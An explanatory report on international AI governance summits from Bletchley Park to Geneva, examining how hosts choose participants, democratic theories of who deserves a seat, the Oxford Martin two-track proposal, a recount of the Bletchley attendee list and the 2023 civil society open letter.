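# Who takes part in AI governance summits, and how concentrated funding shapes the guest list

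## How AI summits work and who decides the guest list

Governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with company executives, researchers and campaigners. The series has no underlying treaty or permanent office to run it. Each host government chooses the theme, organises the event and largely decides who comes.

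*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo for the University of Oxford written shortly before the Paris summit, describes this procedure. It draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits. Its thirty authors include two people from Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the summits discuss, and staff of several research institutes in the field. Because it is an insiders' account, it is useful on procedure but less neutral about who should be invited.

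### What a summit produces

Governments at a summit usually agree a declaration. Companies may add voluntary commitments, and governments sometimes commission a report. Bletchley produced all three. On the first day, 27 countries and the European Union (EU) joined the UK in agreeing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On the second day, countries backed a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several governments and developers also agreed a plan to test new models before release.

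Summit declarations are political promises that no court can enforce. Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, but three summits later little had changed. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) describes nearly every initiative in it as "voluntary". In most cases the signatories only "take note" of the initiative, a diplomatic phrase that stops short of endorsement.

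The company commitments from New Delhi are similarly modest. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took it as a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped binding agreements would follow.

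Such promises can still change behaviour. At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments secured a promise that companies would present their risk management frameworks in Paris, which gave the companies a deadline. Velasco and colleagues also credit the summits with strengthening companies' safety teams, which is hard to check from outside, and with providing a basis for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. If later rules borrow from summit texts, the participants who can affect the wording gain the most from attending.

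### From Bletchley to Geneva

| Summit | Date | Host's theme | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | About 100 planned; about 150 counted afterwards |
| Seoul | 2024 | Safety, with more on opportunities | Same governments as Bletchley |
| Paris | 2025 | "Action", with tracks on work, innovation and culture | Over 1,000 |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | "Impact", with an emphasis on access and development | 600,000 recorded |
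| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Not yet known |

The official titles moved from safety to action to impact, reflecting a change of subject. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the Paris and New Delhi summits as a move away from governance and safety, towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. Some policymakers made a similar complaint to Nolan, who reported that New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The Geneva theme puts prosperity and safe use side by side (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). A Swiss minister announced the Geneva summit's dates in July 2026 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026).

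The attendance figures count different things, so their apparent several-thousandfold rise in just over two years does not measure how much the summits grew. The hosts at Bletchley set 100 in advance as a ceiling for a closed meeting, and later counted about 150 representatives. Neither figure includes the hundreds of people who attended consultation events beforehand. The Paris figure is the total number of participants.

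The Indian government page Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) puts in-person attendance at the New Delhi summit at approximately 600,000. However, a public exhibition ran alongside the summit, filling more than 70,000 square metres, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's press office. Organisers kept the exhibition open for an extra day. Akashvani News (2026), the state broadcaster, put combined "footfall" for the summit and exhibition at over 500,000. Footfall commonly means entries, so a student who came on three days may be counted three times.

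The same broadcaster counted over 500 AI leaders, more than 100 founders and chief executives, 150 academics and nearly 400 chief technical officers. If the groups do not overlap, that is roughly 1,150 people, close to the Paris total. This number is a better basis for comparing guest lists than 600,000.

Government attendance is a steadier measure, and it grew. Britain invited 28 governments (counting the EU as one) to Bletchley, and the same 28 took part in Seoul. France expected more than 90 countries in Paris, and India received delegations from more than 100. Nolan reported 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration at the close of the summit. The ministry's list now has 92, from 90 countries, the EU and one United Nations agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

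### How a host puts a summit together

A country becomes host by volunteering. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland prepared its offer with India, secured the money and declared its willingness to host in January 2026, leaving the final decision to the New Delhi summit. The Swiss president announced there, to a session of leaders and ministers, that Geneva would host in 2027. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. A government that cannot pay for or staff a summit is unlikely ever to control a guest list.

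The host's choice of theme then determines much of the guest list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction limited Bletchley mainly to two dangers: misuse of advanced models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control over them. It accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were serious, but left them to other international processes and national governments. There is a fair case for this narrow focus, since other bodies were already working on those issues and a small meeting on a narrow subject is more likely to reach agreement. But it leaves people whose expertise lies outside the theme, such as a trade union's automation specialist, with little claim to a seat.

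Officials next turn the theme into an agenda. In diplomacy, a "sherpa" is the personal representative who prepares a summit for a leader. For Bletchley, the British Prime Minister had two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford. On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives and announced that the two men were beginning discussions with countries and some frontier AI organisations. A minister had met a cross-section of civil society groups the week before, and the government said the objectives built on early consultation.

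Even so, access was uneven. According to *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, key countries and frontier developers already had invitations, while the role of academics and civil society was still unclear. Participants who join early can argue about the objectives that latecomers have to work within.

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* quotes Clifford on the "very tough decisions" about whom to invite. The venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion, so they restricted company places to firms building the most powerful models. Many start-ups and investors had wanted to come. Clifford denied wanting to shut them out and said the aim was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous. This criterion is at least public, so outsiders can check the company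 list against it. It also gave the largest developers time with ministers that their smaller competitors did not get.

Scheduling and travel costs keep some people away from summits even when anyone may register. New Delhi was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation, but its dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo credit that observation to Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, and they expect visas and prices to be a barrier in Geneva.

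The decision track is the closed part of a summit, where governments, sometimes with companies, negotiate declarations and commitments. At Bletchley, a smaller group of leaders met on the second day. *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that organisers in New Delhi set aside 19 February for restricted sessions. Governments also exchange drafts, and attendees who never see them have little chance of changing the text. One Council of the European Union document contains a revised text of the New Delhi Declaration, with the letters A, B and C as placeholders for the names of endorsing countries.

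Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complained to Nolan that risks ranging from child safety to loss of control were discussed in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome. Neither of those examples appears in the declaration, but that does not show who kept them out. Some 90 countries had to accept the text, including the United States, whose delegation had little interest in global governance, so the wording would likely have been vague whoever else had attended.

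People who don't get into the main meeting often attend side events, which take place around a summit but have no formal part in its outcome. Before Bletchley, the British government and its partners held 24 such meetings, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement. Attendees raised concerns about disinformation, bias and job losses, and some feared that complex rules would favour the technology giants over smaller firms.

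Ministers said these views helped shape the discussions, and present-day harms did come up at Bletchley. But the four official partner events that the government first announced ran from 11 to 25 October, more than five weeks after it published the objectives. By then the scope was largely fixed, though guests could still contribute to the discussions.

Other organisers now hold their own meetings, such as AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, alongside the summits. Alanoca and Okolo observe that these meetings have become more established as the official agendas have narrowed. An official partner is already planning a large one for Geneva, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

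### The participants and the terms

Governments have the strongest position at a summit because they negotiate and endorse the declarations. International bodies, such as United Nations agencies, also attend and occasionally endorse a text. Companies matter because only they can carry out promises about their own models. Velasco and colleagues describe a trade-off between including companies, which brings technical knowledge and makes implementation more likely, and excluding them, which affirms the leading role of states.

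A technical institute researches or tests AI systems. It may be a university laboratory, a non-profit or a state body, such as the AI Safety Institute that Britain launched at Bletchley. Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, including rights groups, trade unions, charities and campaign groups. Academics form a separate group where the records allow. Funders can also take part themselves. At Bletchley, for example, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation joined Britain, Canada, the United States and others in announcing an £80 million programme for AI in Africa.

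In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, academics and civil society all have a formal role. A summit is not multistakeholder if campaigners only listen while governments and companies negotiate, even if the audience is mixed.

Much of the argument about guest lists is about agenda-setting, or which questions participants discuss. Long-term risks are dangers expected mainly from more capable future AI, such as loss of human control or catastrophic misuse. "Long-term" is the customary label, though many who worry about these dangers think they could arrive soon. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, including discrimination, surveillance, job loss and fraud. The categories overlap. Several people at Bletchley worried about AI interference in elections, which could fit either category depending on how capable a system it requires.

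Money influences summits through the participants' budgets. An organisation's main funder is the source that supplies the largest share of its income. Funding is concentrated when a few sources pay for a large share of the participants of one kind. Suppose a host invites ten civil society organisations and the same foundation is the main funder of six. The ten then have fewer independent backers than a reader of the guest list would assume. The same is true when one company pays for most of the university laboratories, or one government for most of the testing institutes. A funder-linked organisation is a participant that is itself a funder, or that depends on one funder for a large, stated share of its income.

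Capture is a much stronger charge. It means that public decisions come to serve a special interest instead of the public. Alanoca and Okolo use the word about corporate influence on the summits, citing technology companies' role in setting the tone in New Delhi. A funding table cannot establish capture by itself, because a donor may support groups that already agree with it. Even then, the money can affect which of those groups can afford to send someone.

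A host drawing up a guest list, or a critic judging one, therefore has to decide whom the summit should invite and whether the participants' funders shape what everyone else hears.

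## Deciding who has a claim to a seat

A host can justify an invitation on four grounds: the guest may be affected by the outcome, know something the others do not, be able to carry out or block the outcome, or hold public authority. Many guests can claim more than one of these. The grounds support different roles, so a guest who deserves a hearing does not always deserve a part in negotiating the text.

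### Being affected by the outcome

In democratic theory, the all-affected principle is the idea that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and its current use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The slogan "no taxation without representation" rests on a similar intuition. *The Right to AI* (2025) extends the argument to AI systems, which influence who gets a loan or a university place and what political material people see. On this view, citizens should be able to deliberate about the data these systems use, their goals and the means of redress.

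Dahl also saw the difficulty with this principle. A friend from Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much. Any full version of the principle needs a limit, and *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) asks whether the effect on a person's interests must be actual, probable or only possible.

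The choice between counting actual effects and counting possible ones matters because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made. Suppose a summit is considering whether to ask companies to test hiring software for bias. If it agrees, the companies bear the cost of testing. If it does nothing, the software may go on rejecting good applicants. A rule that counted only actual effects would give the companies a say only in the first case and the applicants a say only in the second, though both have something at stake from the start.

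In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin argued for giving a vote to everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Lagerspetz explained in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) that almost anyone has an interest in almost any decision, because money or time that goes to one purpose could always have gone to another. Goodin accepted that, in principle, "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything". Since nobody could organise such a vote, Goodin proposed looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

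Lagerspetz objects that the principle does not help us find that arrangement. If a decision cannot go to all of humanity, it does not follow that a nation is better placed to make it than a town. A summit host with 150 places has the same problem, because knowing that eight billion people have a claim does not help the host choose whom to invite. AI comes close to giving all of them a claim. Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the premise that AI affects everyone and conclude that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy.

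Warren gives the most useful reply in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, which counts only effects on essential interests, meaning people's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own lives. Food, education and security matter, but missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. The larger the effect, the stronger the claim. Voting can satisfy it, but so can public argument, protest, legal standing and representation by advocacy groups. This approach suits a summit because the public does not vote there.

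Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes has favoured the wealthy in the past, however. Lagerspetz recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid. The justification was that public decisions affected wealthier people more. A developer with billions invested in AI could make the same argument. Warren's restriction to essential interests would exclude most of the developer's claim, since a fall in profits does not usually stop anyone from governing their own life. But at a summit, someone working for the host judges which interests are essential.

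Other critics doubt that participation is the right remedy. Fung and Gray summarise an argument by Anna Stilz that a minority can have full voting rights and still be too small to protect itself, as may happen to the Navajo in the United States. Joseph Carens argues similarly that in immigration policy the content of a decision matters more than who took part in it. If a faulty system refuses someone a loan, inviting that person to a summit does not protect anyone else from the system. Still, summits create no enforceable rights, so speaking there is one of the few ways to get such protection discussed.

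Lagerspetz ends by accepting a weaker version, in which people whose lives are significantly affected by a decision have a right to be heard, though not an equal share in making it. This can include a right to be informed, to be consulted, and sometimes to ask for the decision to be reconsidered. This is a reasonable standard for summits, but it still needs a limit on who counts, and Warren's criterion of essential interests is the best one available.

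### Knowledge, power and public authority

Knowledge is the simplest reason to defend for giving someone a seat. Ministers discussing tests of AI models need to know what the tests can detect, and much of that expertise is in companies. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, point out that OpenAI and DeepMind work partly as research institutes, whose papers inform regulation. The objection is that the best-informed people often have a stake in the answer, and that knowing how a system works gives nobody the right to decide what society should want from it. Erman and Furendal also describe the convenient story that the technology is too complex for elected officials to regulate alone. A host can address most of these concerns by inviting experts as advisers and making sure someone independent can challenge them.

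Useful knowledge is not always technical. Fung and Gray retell an example from a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich on the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation's HIV programme in Botswana. After about $100 million of support for treatment and care, deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality increased and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the programme drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care by paying much more. That explanation may be wrong or incomplete, but local health workers were well placed to warn of the risk. The foundation's technocratic approach gave people in Botswana little opportunity to influence its decisions.

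The third ground for a seat is power over the outcome, an argument that comes mainly from writing on climate diplomacy. *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) reviews proposals for a "club of the relevant" of countries that could wreck an agreement or do most to make it work. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, since only they can keep promises about their models.

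Power is also the reason many people want to regulate these companies, so rewarding it with a seat seems perverse. Erman and Furendal warn that, at worst, including them leads to regulatory capture. But leaving a powerful company out does not reduce its power. The sensible compromise is to let it negotiate what it will promise, but not decide what governments should ask for.

It is also unclear who has enough power to qualify. Falkner compares countries by their share of world emissions, economic output and population. The United States, China, India, Russia and the EU rank in the top ten on all three measures. Japan, Canada and Brazil do so on two, and nine more countries, including Nigeria and Bangladesh, on only one. Rankings by computing power, number of AI researchers and number of users would probably differ just as much. A host that says a summit is for "leading AI countries" should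 say which measure it used.

The remaining ground for claiming a seat is public authority. Erman and Furendal reserve the term "democratic agents" for bodies that others have authorised to decide on their behalf. Voters can authorise a body directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body can delegate authority, as when member governments appoint the European Commission. Companies at a summit represent only themselves. Most campaign groups also lack this authority, however good their cause, but governments can delegate it to them. The Geneva Conventions, for instance, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law.

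Many governments at AI summits did not win a free election, and those that did are accountable only to their own citizens. A rival theory, the all-subjected principle, allows this limit because it gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting law. That keeps the number of claimants manageable. But Warren replies that people now suffer serious effects from decisions by governments and firms they have no legal tie to. The all-subjected principle, applied strictly, would also give no one a seat at a summit, because nobody has to obey summit declarations.

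Governments should still hold the negotiating seats, because only they can turn a promise into law and enforce it. That is not a reason to exclude everyone else, although inviting campaigners does not give a summit the democratic authority of a parliament. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on public participation in AI, warns that participation exercises run by private actors or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics, and that any invitation leaves some people out.

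### Five hard cases

A data labeller in Kenya tags text or images that companies use to train AI models. The work affects the labeller's income and health, and the labeller knows things about it that a minister does not. *The Right to AI* separately argues that producing data gives people a claim to a say over the systems built from it. Kenya's government had a seat at Bletchley, but Fung and Gray report Terry Macdonald's argument that governments are sometimes more beholden to multinational companies than to their own citizens, and that communities in the supply chain should be able to bypass them when this happens.

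A single labeller picked by the host cannot represent thousands of workers. A union or workers' association could choose its own delegate and offer that person some protection. Thomas Christiano argues in the same collection that the party with more at stake in a bargain often has less power, because its alternatives are worse. A labeller who badly needs the job may not dare to criticise the employer in public.

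A small state with no AI industry has public authority, and AI affects its people, but it has almost no power over developers. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe such countries as dependent on systems companies built for other places, often with data that poorly reflects local conditions. *From Global Governance to Nationalism* warns that new trade barriers could deepen this dependence. The usual objection to giving these states a seat is that well over a hundred could make the same claim, and most could not change what a developer does.

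Small states can solve part of this problem by sharing a seat. The African Union, which has 55 member countries, published an AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji report that it covers electronic waste, unemployment, the loss of indigenous knowledge and the threat that data centres may pose to water supplies. A delegate who raised these at a summit would add subjects that richer countries might leave out. A shared seat would not suit states that disagree with their neighbours, and the bloc would have to decide who speaks.

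A company whose product is under discussion has knowledge and power but no public mandate, and it has an interest in the result. It should be present when governments negotiate its commitments or need its technology explained, but not when they decide what they want from it. Erman and Furendal accept that companies can strengthen transparency and accountability, provided their public support for these values is more than an attempt to win customers' trust. A host can test this by asking the company for evidence that outsiders can check.

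Future generations cannot attend a summit or authorise anyone to attend for them. Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle does not cover them, though appointing someone to defend their interests may still improve a decision. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, goes further and denies that present decisions can affect people several generations away, while acknowledging that this is not the generally accepted view. On either view, researchers who study long-term risks can claim a seat for their expertise, but not as authorised representatives of future generations.

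The last case is a foundation that pays for half the experts at a summit. The foundation holds no public authority, and the outcome will have little effect on its essential interests. Jennifer Rubenstein, another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection, describes an "exclusive face" of the all-affected principle, under which people unaffected by a decision should not influence it. This counts against giving influence to organisations that exist to help others, including foundations. Saunders-Hastings and Reich would instead have them share decisions with the people they aim to help.

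A foundation that offers to pay for part of what a summit agrees to do has a better claim to a seat, because it can carry out what it promises. The Gates Foundation was in this position when it joined the programme for AI in Africa announced at Bletchley. Paying for other guests does not strengthen a foundation's claim.

Experts supported by the same funder keep their claims to a seat, since an expert on model testing doesn't know less because of who pays their salary. But because they share a funder, the host should look for experts with other backers before treating their view as a consensus.

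### Small meetings and broad ones

A summit cannot seat everyone who has a claim to attend, and there are good reasons to keep it small. Falkner explains that a smaller group has fewer national interests to reconcile and needs fewer side deals. Negotiators who meet in private can also build trust and have less reason to perform for an audience at home. In early talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade pact, a small group of major economies met away from the industries that wanted protection and agreed several rounds of trade liberalisation.

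The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 is another favourite example. Two weeks of talks among all countries failed to produce a treaty. At the end, leaders from the most important emitters, including the United States, China and India, met informally and agreed the Copenhagen Accord. Later UN agreements absorbed the accord, but it was a short political statement, not a treaty. The small group rescued something from the meeting but did not solve the problem.

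Supporters of small climate meetings disagree about how small they should be. The writer Moisés Naím recommends the smallest number of countries that can have the largest possible impact, which he puts at about 20. Others have proposed 12, eight, four, or just the United States and China. They disagree partly because the meetings have different purposes. Building trust among great powers requires having them in the room, but a group that wants to set an ambitious example may do better without the reluctant ones.

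Eckersley (2012), however, in *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations*, calls exclusive small meetings elitist, procedurally unjust and likely to serve the interests of those inside. Closing the trade talks protected them from lobbyists, but it would also have kept out workers and consumers. Small meetings also do not change what countries want. Falkner doubts that such meetings can overcome the structural barriers to an ambitious climate agreement, though they can improve dialogue and make bargaining easier.

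Broad talks have also produced results that a club of large emitters might never have put on its agenda. *The power of the process*, an article from the International Institute for Environment and Development, cites the fund for climate loss and damage that countries agreed to at the COP27 conference, which depended on years of slow progress in talks among all countries. At COP30, the group of Least Developed Countries proposed tripling the money for adaptation to climate change, and other groups supported the proposal.

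Eckersley proposes a small council of the countries most capable of acting, those most responsible for the problem and those most vulnerable to it. This is a good model for AI summits because it keeps the group small without making power the only basis for membership. Choosing the most vulnerable countries would be harder for AI than for climate change, though, because there is no equivalent of a flood map to show where AI will do the most damage.

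The AI summits provide little evidence about how the number of participants affects results. Bletchley and Seoul produced more specific safety plans than the much broader New Delhi summit, but the hosts had also changed the topic by then, so the longer guest list may explain little of the difference.

### The Oxford Martin proposal

Velasco and colleagues derive four ways of choosing participants from this trade-off. Theirs is the most detailed proposal for the summit series so far, and it deals mainly with countries.

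| Method | Who takes part | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven selection | Guests of the host, who may consult the previous and next hosts | Fast decisions; guests suit the agenda | Attendance varies from year to year; risk of apparent favouritism |
| Curated membership | A set group of countries that meet agreed criteria | Continuity, focus and possibly stronger commitments; others know how to qualify | A few powerful countries may dominate; fair criteria are hard to agree |
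| Blended model | A permanent core, plus countries that the host invites | Continuity with a wider range of views | Tension between core members and guests |
| Universal participation | Any country that wants to come | Broad legitimacy and the most varied views | Slow decisions, weak outcomes and a sprawling agenda |

They recommend combining curated membership with the blended model, in two tracks. Track 1 would be for negotiations on the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's best. Track 2 would include a broader set of countries and would be for discussions of AI's wider effects on society and how it can serve the public interest.

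The criteria for joining Track 1 could include a country's AI capabilities, its legal control over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its regulation. Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the EU and five of its countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America. Thirteen governments that Britain invited to Bletchley are missing from the list, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

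Track 1 countries would have a good deal of power. They would form the steering committee, set their track's agenda, help decide who joins Track 2 and choose future hosts from among themselves. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit, is not on the list. The list is only a suggestion, and the criteria would be reviewed regularly, but Switzerland's omission shows how quickly a fixed core could exclude a willing and useful host.

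Velasco and colleagues also want the leading AI companies in Track 1 because of their central role in developing the technology. If only countries can be members, the companies could be observers. The paper expects choosing them to be fairly easy because there are only a handful. Observer status could fit the compromise over company power as long as the companies leave when governments discuss what to demand of them, but the proposal does not include that condition.

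Civil society has no such defined place. Velasco and colleagues call its perspectives "essential", along with those of industry and technical experts, and mention the Paris summit's working groups and affiliated events as one way to include them. They do not say whether a trade union or a rights group could observe Track 1, speak in Track 2 or see a draft. They warn that steering committees fail when non-governmental members are only tokens, but they propose a committee drawn from Track 1.

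The backgrounds of the thirty contributors may help explain the emphasis. The contributors include a former adviser to the British Prime Minister who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, and academics from Oxford, Cambridge, Montréal and Tsinghua. Besides the Google DeepMind staff, others come from safety and governance institutes, including the French Center for AI Safety, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Concordia AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is also represented, but no trade union or human rights organisation is.

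People from a company and from specialist institutes helped design the proposed forum, in which companies and specialists would matter more. This does not make the proposal wrong, and not every contributor agrees with every recommendation.

The defence of a narrow Track 1 is that countries with fewer resources already have a voice elsewhere, such as in the United Nations' more open Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This is fair if Track 1 deals only with matters that its members alone can settle, but less convincing for dangers that cross borders. Countries outside the sixteen-member core can discuss the benefits of AI but have no vote on how to manage its most serious risks, even though an accident could harm them too.

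### From the purpose to the guest list

A host can avoid some of these problems by leaving names until last:

1. Write down what the summit should produce, and who would have to act on it.
2. Give negotiating seats to those people and to the public authorities that will answer for the result.
3. List the facts that the negotiators will need. Invite people who know them, including at least one expert who does not depend on the organisations under discussion.
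4. List the groups whose essential interests the outcome could damage, and ask each to choose someone who can comment before the text is final.
5. Look for guests whom none of the four grounds supports, and for groups that nobody in the room can speak for.

Suppose a summit's purpose is to get companies to commit to testing new models before release. Only developers can keep that promise, so those with the most capable models need negotiating seats. So do governments with legal control over those developers, and governments whose institutes will run or check the tests. It would make sense for the governments to meet alone first to agree what the tests must cover and what should happen if a model fails.

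Technical institutes would advise on whether the tests can detect what the companies say they detect. At least one institute should receive no money from a participating developer. The people who might be harmed if a dangerous model passed are too many to seat, but some can point to specific gaps. A speaker from the African Union could ask whether the tests work in Swahili or Hausa, and a labellers' association could describe what its members see when they review harmful output. These guests need time to review the draft more than a place on stage. The meeting could have forty or fifty people, and a foundation would have a role only if it were paying for some of the testing.

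A declaration on AI and jobs needs a different guest list. Governments would have to act on it through employment law, training and welfare, so labour ministries matter more than technology ministries. No small group of countries can do this for the rest. The declaration's value depends mostly on how many governments accept it, which is a reason to invite all that are willing. A smaller group could still draft the text, with members from countries that develop AI, countries that mainly buy it, and countries whose workers do outsourced jobs that it might replace.

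Employers and trade unions would have strong claims, because they can carry out much of what governments agree and their members bear the effects. Lagerspetz notes that many organisations already hear affected people as groups with their own representatives. Here the Kenyan labellers' delegate should help shape the text itself, since pay and conditions in the AI industry are part of the subject. Informal workers, who often have no union, would need a separate invitation through whatever associations they have.

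AI developers would attend mainly as experts on what their systems can do. They know less than hospitals, banks or call centres about how employers will use those systems, so they have no claim to the largest share of the business seats. A company that deserved a negotiating seat at the meeting on model testing might therefore get only a short session at this one, even though its staff and product are the same. Labour economists and national statistics offices could check the forecasts of both developers and employers.

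## Counting who was invited

An outsider can start judging a guest list by copying it into a spreadsheet with one row for each organisation, one column for the host's category and another for the category the outsider would assign. The Bletchley list is good for practice because it is long enough to be worth counting and some of its categories are misleading.

### Recounting the Bletchley list

The UK government's list of organisations that had confirmed they would attend is dated 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. About a week earlier, Byline Times (2023) had reported that the responsible department would not release the names and called this normal for such summits. Critics therefore had to prepare their case before they could check it against the list.

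The list names 120 bodies and leaves out the British government. The table compares the host's categories with a second set that separates academics from civil society and gives funders their own row.

| Type of body | Host's categories | Sorted again |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society together | 46 (38.3%) | – |
| Universities, academies and research institutes | – | 25 (20.8%) |
| Civil society | – | 19 (15.8%) |
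| Funders | – | 2 (1.7%) |
| Companies and trade bodies | 40 (33.3%) | 38 (31.7%) |
| Governments and state agencies | 27 (22.5%) | 28 (23.3%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (5.8%) | 8 (6.7%) |

Splitting the host's largest category, academia and civil society, makes the most difference. In the official figures, this combined group outnumbers the companies. Without the academics, there are two companies or trade bodies for every civil society organisation.

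Seven bodies also change category. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic and investment organisations of eBay's founder, are both funders, but the host put the first with academia and civil society and the second with the companies. Cohere for AI moves to industry because it was the research arm of Cohere, a developer that the host listed separately among the companies. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights counts as a multilateral body because it belongs to the African Union. Apollo Research and EleutherAI move out of industry, where the host listed them, because they were non-profit research groups at the time.

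The last of the seven is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state research funder that the host also counted as academia or civil society. TIME compares it to DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clifford told the same hearing that the other representative, Jonathan Black, held a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, which is also on the list. Both bodies had good reasons to attend, and there is no evidence that either man arranged the invitation. But a host should record who decided on guests with ties to the organisers.

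Other people would sort some of these bodies differently. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, for example, so counting it as civil society is generous. By this sorting, 35 of the host's 40 "companies" are businesses and two are trade bodies, while UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found 34 technology companies. Differences of one or two are normal and do not change the overall result. UKTN also found that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

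A stricter definition of civil society changes the count more. Excluding three general think tanks (Brookings, Carnegie and RAND) and four organizations that mainly do technical research leaves 12 of the 19, or a tenth of the full list. The 12 include the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute.

Oxford has three entries on the list, and Stanford, Google and Cohere have two each. Counting each parent institution once would reduce the total from 120 to 115. Separate entries may be fair when departments do different work, but an auditor should apply the same rule to companies and universities.

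### Who is missing

The list includes no trade unions or other organisations that workers or consumers join and whose leaders they choose. The large international human rights groups, such as Amnesty International, are also absent.

Lower-income countries were much better represented among governments than among other organisations. Ten of the 27 governments (37%) were from countries the World Bank classed as low- or middle-income, which included China in 2023. Only six of the 84 companies, academic bodies, civil society organisations and funders (7%) were from these countries. Four of the six are Chinese: Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. The other two are the National University of Córdoba in Argentina and Rise Networks, a Nigerian technology and training company.

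Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, called representation of the Global South outside governments "middling at best", which understates the problem. They partly blame the process, because non-government guests learned they were coming a month or less beforehand, when a British visa took three weeks on average. The short notice favoured people who lived nearby or did not need a visa.

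Counting participants by their institution's headquarters is crude, since a Kenyan researcher at an American university counts as American. It does show which countries' institutions were included, and the host chose to publish a list of institutions.

### The open letter of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 signatories called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Three organisations coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation.

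The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Consumers International. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists several British unions and some very large federations, including the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories. The TUC press release describes the signatories first as "organisations, experts and campaigners" and then as more than 100 civil society organisations. The first description is safer because some academics and former government advisers signed as individuals.

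The letter said the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". It called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on remote existential risks from AI systems, and said the makers of those systems were now trying to influence the rules. It described harms that people already experienced, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. It also said that a few technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

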